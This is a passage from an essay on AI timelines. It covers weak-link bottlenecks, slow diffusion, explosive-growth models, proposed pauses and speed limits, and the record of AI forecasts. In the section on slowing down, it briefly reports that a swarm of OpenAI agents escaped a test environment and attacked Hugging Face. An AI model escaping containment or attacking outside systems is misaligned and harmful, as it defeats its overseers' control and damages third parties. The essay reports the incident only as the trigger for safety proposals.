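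METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only AI research, so it shouldn't change the mind of someone who believed in October that AI would stall outside software. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers will hold AI back, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue the case.

### Learning medicine without waiting for patients

An AI lab can produce its own feedback on code by running it. But a doctor learns from whether patients recover, and a negotiator learns from how the other side reacts, and no computer can supply those results before they happen.

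More copies of an AI solve only part of this problem. Suppose that a cancer specialist treats 10,000 patients in a career, and that an AI advises on that many in half a day. To learn which treatment keeps people alive for five years, the AI has to wait five years, just as the specialist does. If the AI needed three such rounds to become an expert, that would take all of Greene's 15 years.

The usual reply is that better AI researchers will find ways to learn from less data. Human experts show that this is possible, since the specialist became one after seeing a few thousand patients and reading a few shelves of books. An AI that learned equally well could also study the records of millions of earlier patients, for whom the five years have already passed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can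 compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and then design a better next experiment.

I find this reply fairly convincing for the expertise stage, which requires AI only to match the best people. Those people learned from past events, and they get slow feedback too, so the human standard is not very high in fields where results take decades. The reply is weaker where experts have never written down what they know, because AI companies would then have to pay them to demonstrate it or put AI to work beside them for a while. It is also still a prediction. GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people, but players find out within minutes whether an idea was right.

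Missing data therefore seems more likely to delay the expertise stage by years than by decades. But going beyond what experts know takes new experiments, which belong mostly to the world stage.

### The slowest step sets the pace

Suppose that developing a product takes 100 weeks, of which engineers spend 90 on design, calculation and paperwork and 10 on testing prototypes. If AI makes the first 90 weeks instant and leaves the testing as it was, the project takes 10 weeks. It is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI will make it any faster. Economists call this the weak-link argument, after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In general,

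speed-up of the whole = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

where u is the share of the time that stays unchanged and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. With u at 10%, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole 5.3-fold. Making it a thousand times faster only brings the figure to 9.9.

For example, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, once Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. The American regulator authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so a perfect AI designer would have saved only about two days.

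But vaccines normally take many years, and the other steps shrank to eleven months without help from AI. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and the virus spread so widely that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. Some of the time could not shrink, because the two doses were four weeks apart and doctors then had to watch for side effects. So the share of a process that stays unchanged depends partly on biology and partly on how badly people want the result.

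Construction times vary just as much. Builders poured the first concrete for two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia in 2013 and finished the second in 2024. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in about four months. Only a little of that difference comes from physics, and much more comes from permits, inspections, supply chains and the availability of experienced workers. Better AI could help with some of these, but it can't speed up approvals that have to wait for a town council meeting.

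Law and trust can keep a person involved in a task even when AI could do it alone. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Thompson, a journalist, notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. A hospital can't transfer that responsibility to software until the law allows it.

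The weak-link argument also has a gap, because it assumes that each pass through the slow step will yield no more than before. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI chose candidates so well that five in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes choosing what to put through the slow step as the main problem for science once reasoning becomes abundant. For example, a simulation might deserve priority because its result would settle a branch of later work.

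### What has happened in laboratories so far

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, has the best data on science. It draws on about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research. In a 45-hour week, that is like having 18% more time.

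Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. Codreanu told Gamble that the kinds of tasks AI may not yet be good at still hold back discovery.

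This is what the weak-link argument predicts, though the survey relies on what scientists remember and report. A backlog can also be useful, because a laboratory that tests the best of fifty ideas should learn more than one that tests the best of five, provided somebody can tell which idea is best. But Codreanu and colleagues found that AI seems to make researchers favour safer questions, which is discouraging.

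Scientists also still use AI mainly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, more than half of a scientist's messages were for reading and writing. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

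### Seventeen times the code, a third more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested whether faster work leads directly to more products in software, a field that needs no laboratory. The study covered more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It matched each programmer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone.

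| What they counted | With all three kinds of AI tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to steps that people still perform, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights for the two,

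output = ((AI code⁻³ + human effort⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling the AI code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of AI code raises it by only 26%.

A study of four app stores found that the number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a larger share of them had hardly any users. Either the extra apps were poor or people had no time to discover them. If the limit is customers' attention, better programming won't remove that limit.

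These results are evidence against assuming that faster coding means faster economic growth. They are less useful for forecasting the effects of top-expert-dominating AI, because the study came out in May 2026, before the strongest current agents, and such an AI could also review and test the code it writes. Programmers may also put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. Demirer and colleagues did not measure software that companies write for their own use, and they warn that their figures may not apply to other industries.

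### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will change the world gradually. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

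Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each happens at its own speed, and faster laboratory research directly speeds up only invention.

Electricity shows how long diffusion can take. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920. Factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit. If the research and expertise stages took eight years and diffusion then took forty, the world stage would end around 2074. An average 40-year-old today would die about eight years before that, but a child born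 in 2026 would be about 48.

Narayanan has a more recent example, which O'Reilly quotes. According to Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using reasoning models on a given day, although these were much better at hard questions. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to longer reasoning automatically, and within days Altman put the figures at 7% and 24%. This weakens the example, because use rose without people changing their habits, after OpenAI removed the menu they had used to choose a model.

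Narayanan most recently made the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the ICML machine learning conference. He said that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and that he wasn't very worried about AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor expect diffusion to limit the effects of even self-improving AI.

Their case is weakest at the word "unless". People had to learn to use all the earlier technologies, so those technologies spread only as fast as people changed their habits. If an AI can do an entire job, the firm's staff don't have to learn anything. And if the firm is slow to adopt it, a new competitor made up largely of AI might take its customers. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has more than tripled this year, which is already far faster than electricity spread. But most of that revenue comes from tools that people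 operate, so it doesn't show that the discontinuity has arrived.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the singularity would never happen, rather than just be delayed. In their account, AI changes society only as fast as people and institutions adapt, so people would, almost by definition, keep up with the change. The world stage would then never end, though society would still become rich and very different.

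### Robots that build robots

The opposite case starts from the loop behind the population curve that failed in November, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could repair this loop, because a growing economy can buy more AI workers even if people don't have more children. He considered it plausible that annual growth in world output, now about 3%, would exceed 30% at some point this century.

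In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

Software alone can't cause growth of that kind for long, since somebody has to build the power stations, mines and factories. If robots can do this work, they can also build more robots. The growth of such an economy is roughly

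growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − wear

| Case | Share reinvested | Output per dollar of machinery | Wear | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's economy | 25% | $0.33 | 5% | 3% | 21 years |
| Robots do all the work, high investment | 60% | $0.33 | 5% | 15% | 5 years |
| The same, with machines at half the cost | 60% | $0.67 | 5% | 35% | 2.3 years |

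Today, an economy that reinvested 60% of its output would soon run short of people to operate the new machines, so each further machine would add less. Robots remove that limit, but the table also shows that replacing workers isn't enough to reach 30%. People would have to invest a larger share of output than even China, which invests a little over 40%, and the machines would have to become much cheaper. Better AI could well make them cheaper, though the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

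The clearest weakness in the case for explosive growth is that it depends on robots that don't exist. Today's robots struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen, and mines and building sites are harder. More robots also wouldn't create more land, copper ore or planning permission, and a shortage of any of these could limit growth. If factory goods became almost free, people might spend a larger share of their income on things machines can't supply, such as a house by the sea or the company of other people. Total output would then grow more slowly than factory output.

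Regulation might be a weaker obstacle than it looks, because only one large country would need to allow rapid growth. If a country with a tenth of the world's output allowed robots to build robots and grew 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew 3%, its output would match everyone else's in less than ten years. Long before then, its rivals would be under strong pressure to copy it or stop it.

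Explosive growth also differs from a singularity. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, and although life there changed enormously, people planned careers and raised families throughout. People can also lose track of a field without an economic boom. In October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts to read at once, in a year when the world economy grew at an ordinary rate. Mathematics is an easy case because it needs almost no physical work, but well before robots are widespread, AI might also design software, weapons or financial products faster than people can understand them.

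The world stage could therefore take about five to forty years, if it ends at all. It is the least certain of the three stages. Finishing in five years would require something like the urgency of 2020 across much of the economy, while forty years is roughly how long electric motors took to spread. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, calls this the dispute over "imminent transformation" and notes that some people expect a century of technological progress in a decade.

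### Slowing down on purpose

These delays would all be unplanned, but in late 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories also began to ask for a deliberate slowdown. The main trigger was an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules compulsory.

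Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed a week later with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He first wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for researchers to make AI safer before it reached critical levels of capability. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

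On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with speed limits on AI that improves AI. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei's proposed law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

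A waiting period directly lengthens generation time, the time it takes to complete one round of AI building better AI. Anthropic has lately released a model about every ten weeks. An extra 14 days would make each round 20% longer, and an extra 60 to 90 days would make it roughly twice as long. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. But a fixed wait would stop the rounds from shrinking towards zero. A compulsory wait of 90 days would limit a company to about four rounds a year, however capable its AI became, while a wait of 14 days would allow up to 26.

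Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want all leading laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limit only as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

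Governments have so far agreed on less. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. In the letter, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute calls it "highly uncertain" how far AI's part in building AI will go. Amodei mentions a hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents, and a White House accord that supports embedded evaluators.

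Companies may also want limits that suit them. In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leading company benefits if every company keeps its current position. That is a good reason for outsiders to do the checking, but it doesn't mean the proposals are insincere, and Anthropic does lose something from a six-week delay.

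### How long would a pause have to last?

A pause prevents someone from seeing the singularity only if it lasts longer than the time they would otherwise have lived after the singularity. The table shows that time for the three lifetimes, under different assumptions about when the singularity would come without a pause.

| Wait without a pause | Greene (15 years left) | A 40-year-old (40 years) | A newborn (80 years) |
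|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 7 years | 32 years | 72 years |
| 14 years | 1 year | 26 years | 66 years |
| 25 years | already too late | 15 years | 55 years |
| 45 years | already too late | already too late | 35 years |

Amodei's pause of a year or two would make Greene miss the singularity only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last year or two of her 15 remaining years. The pause would make no difference to most 40-year-olds and almost none to a newborn, for whom it would have to last decades to matter.

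A pause is also likely to delay progress by less than its own length. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If companies stopped large training runs for two years but kept buying chips at that rate to serve their customers, they would restart with about six times as many chips. That is more than a year of the usual growth in training compute, so they would end up less than a year behind where they would have been without the pause. Investors might buy fewer chips during a pause, which would make the delay longer.

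Scientists have paused research before. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different species, and within a year they had written safety rules and begun to resume. Bans on human cloning, which many countries introduced after the birth of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, have lasted much longer, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned person since. But hardly anyone stood to make money from cloning people, and no government feared that a rival would do it first.

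The limit that Altman and Brockman propose could do more than any pause, because it has no end date. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. People can more or less follow the progress of an AI they can monitor, so a permanent limit of this kind would rule out the singularity instead of postponing it. But it would have to bind every capable developer in every country. It would need to hold for 15 years to cover the rest of Greene's lifetime and until about 2106 to cover a newborn's, while the chips and knowledge needed to break it became cheaper every year.

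## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Most forecasters' dates don't account for deliberate slowdowns. Researchers who take part in the large surveys assume that science will continue without major disruption. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as technically feasible. Pauses or limits on the pace of development would push all these dates back.

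Forecast dates still range from next year to next century, and the later ones mostly come from large groups. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave its estimates this spring, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, presents them alongside other forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters answered separately from AI experts.

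Smaller groups and websites tend to give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter a forecast. Sentinel, a group of forecasters, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

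Many of these forecasters predict "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI with the general abilities of a person. They define it differently, so the table gives each one's milestone.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance | Method | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Human-level machine intelligence (every task) | 50% by 2047 | Survey | October 2023 |
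| AI researchers, other question | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Same survey | October 2023 |
| LEAP panel | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050 | Expert panel | April–May 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Six years of AI progress (2018–2024) fit into two | 8% within a few years | Pilot study | By February 2026 |
| Metaculus | AGI, judged by fixed tests | About 2030 | Open forecasting site | 2025 |
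| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Models and judgement | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Models and judgement | November 2026 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Group judgement | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | By about 2029 | Own judgement | October 2026 |
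| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", able to do what people can typically do with their minds | 65% before 2028 | Own judgement | November 2026 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Computing trends | 1999 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Computing trends | 2005 |
| Gary Marcus (sceptic) | AI does eight of ten hard tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-standard book | Not by the end of 2027 | Public bet | December 2024 |
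| Rodney Brooks (sceptic) | Robots as dexterous as people | After 2036 | Own judgement | January 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (sceptics) | AI transforms the economy | Decades, no fixed date | Comparison with older technologies | 2025 |

Only Kurzweil gives a date for the singularity itself. The gap between LEAP's forecast of 2050 and Legg's 65% chance before 2028 is also partly due to their different milestones, since an AI could match a typical person at most mental work and still perform worse than the best tenth of specialists. But Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often disagree widely even when they share definitions and data.

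Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October, predicts only "AGI 2027", so Lee asks how anybody will grade it in a year's time. Benaich did grade his ten predictions for the past year, and counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### Every task or every occupation

The two survey dates in the table differ by 69 years, although both come from the same research organisation in the same month. Grace and colleagues split their participants at random between two questions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

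Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet the researchers gave 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to miss when thinking about "every task". Smaller differences between questions also affect the forecasts. Some participants gave the year in which the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for a fixed year. Sarma and colleagues report that differences of this sort can move the date for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

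The date 2047 also depends partly on how the answers were combined. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices. Suppose one researcher is certain of 2035 and another of 2135. The average of their curves jumps to 50% in 2035 and stays there for a century, so a third researcher's opinion would decide the combined date.

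Researchers' forecasts have also changed considerably. In 2016, they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. The date had hardly changed six years later. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported it as 2059, later revised to 2060. In the October 2023 survey, little more than a year later, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than before. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The organisers had also begun recruiting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, which makes the comparison less exact. The date for a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

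In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered a newer survey, whose results AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but AI did so 21 months after the survey, as Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

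Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven answered. They checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but this check can't show whether people with strong views on the future of AI were more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part in 2023 because many questions took the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity.

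### What researchers think about the loop

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, conducted in 2016. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. Of the respondents, 29% thought Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and the other half thought it unlikely.

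Researchers still disagreed nine years later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, and nine were academics. Most expected AI to become very good at coding first and then to take over more and more of AI research. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics doubted explosive growth more than the researchers at AI companies did.

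Laboratory staff see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does, so they may be better informed. They also chose to work at companies that are trying to build such systems, and they often receive shares that will be worth more if the companies succeed. Academics are less exposed to the industry's enthusiasm, but few have the compute to see what happens at the largest scale. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations.

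Superforecasters are more doubtful than AI specialists that AI progress will speed up sharply. In the pilot study, experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already outperformed people on month-long research projects.

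### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development within about two years. In November 2026, after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, its forecasters concluded that something close to this would probably happen on schedule. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and one large model.

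| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

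An earlier forecast shows how the uplift method works. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked at coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and he thought coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. With a present uplift of only 1.3, the date becomes early 2029. The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. If that were ten months and the present uplift were still 2, the wait would be 42 months.

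The large model simulates AI development thousands of times, with different values for uncertain quantities such as how much compute each improvement takes. In November the forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 that month, the speed-up they inferred from METR's figures. Half of those runs reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution grew less steeply in the runs that remained.

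Filtering runs this way is reasonable if the model is roughly right, but there were few runs to keep. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. The remaining runs are therefore unusual, and whatever made them fast so far tends to keep them fast. If METR's estimate is too high, or the acceleration has a cause the model leaves out, the filter keeps the wrong runs.

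To move from 4% to even odds, a forecaster would have to consider METR's findings 24 times as likely if the speed-up really was that large as if it was not. A factor of 24 seems too high, since METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. But the 4% came from a model that may have been badly wrong, so nobody should hold on to it too firmly. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion.

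The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on what Anthropic has said about its own research, and the filtered model depends on METR's estimate for the same company. A mistake about Anthropic would shift most of the dates together.

The forecasters combine all this with personal judgement to reach their final figures. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. This range depends on the assumption that AI gains expertise in every other field soon after, which sceptics dispute most.

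### Seventy years of dates

Early AI researchers were much too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected before 2000 did not arrive either.

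Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are less informative about the present, because Simon and Minsky had no trend to measure, only a few impressive programs and a theory of how thinking works. Forecasters now have years of scores, costs and time horizons. Some later forecasts have also held up better. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Legg has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2011.

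The recent record leans the other way. In October 2026 Todd scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
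| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would arrive within six months took six to eighteen months.

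AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did expect such progress, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

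Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier rate. He also misread percentage scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to success than it looks.

Forecasters underestimated what machines could do in tests but were right that the economy would carry on much as before (see the last row of the table). That fits a short research stage and a long world stage, but it is weak evidence because nobody has yet seen what more capable AI would do to the economy. And forecasters did worst on questions about mathematics and code, where developers can score results automatically.

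AI Forecast Ledger judges company leaders more harshly than Todd does. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September, only one of the five that had been settled had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd is more lenient because he counts a prediction that comes true a year late as nearly right. His standard is more useful for estimating the date of a singularity within a lifetime.

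*AI 2027* has done surprisingly well so far. Its creators estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They have an interest in judging their own forecast favorably, and they admit misses, including a Chinese national AI project that hasn't appeared.

### Forecasters who changed their minds twice

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was still writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November he moved his estimate back to 2027.

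Eli Lifland's forecast moved further. In August his median date for AI that fully automates coding was January 2030. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Ryan Greenblatt had moved in the other direction in 2025, lowering his odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He did so because progress that year had not been unusually fast and he thought most routes to such an early date needed a breakthrough.

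Forecasters can reasonably change their minds, but someone whose estimate moves three years in three months can't know the date to within three years. A steady drift in one direction is more revealing, because well-judged estimates should move later about as often as earlier. The estimate in the researchers' survey moved from 2061 to about 2060 and then to 2047, which suggests that the participants kept underrating new evidence.

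Ajeya Cotra's best-known forecast shows how one wrong input can produce such a drift. In 2020 she estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. A review by Scott Alexander, quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found she had been close on spending and the price of compute. But she had assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a fivefold gain and 200% to more than 700-fold.

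### Dates just inside a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected this to become possible around the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation about other technologies. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly based the Maes–Garreau law on their observations. It holds that people expect a great and welcome change to come just before they die, the latest it could still benefit them.

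Three famous examples seem to fit, but they are weak evidence because fitting examples are easy to find. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. Good was 83 at the end of 1999, his deadline for an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and compared the dates with how long each forecaster could expect to live. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, as they should have if the law held. More than a third of the forecasters, regardless of age, expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts and laypeople gave similar dates.

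That habit may be worse than the one Kelly described, because a date 20 years away is near enough to be exciting but far enough away that few people will remember the forecast. Many forecasts from late 2026 instead name a year within the next three, so it will soon be clear whether they were right.

Diane Greene, by contrast, put the singularity beyond her own lifetime, which wishful thinking about immortality can't explain. Rodney Brooks, who was born a few months before her, made a similar but more formal forecast in January 2018. He published a list of dated predictions that included the category "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", and used it for a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

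"Not in my lifetime" is an attractive forecast because it makes the speaker sound sober and, if true, can't be confirmed while the speaker is alive. It may also mean only "a very long time", in which case Greene's age in 2016 had little to do with the forecast.

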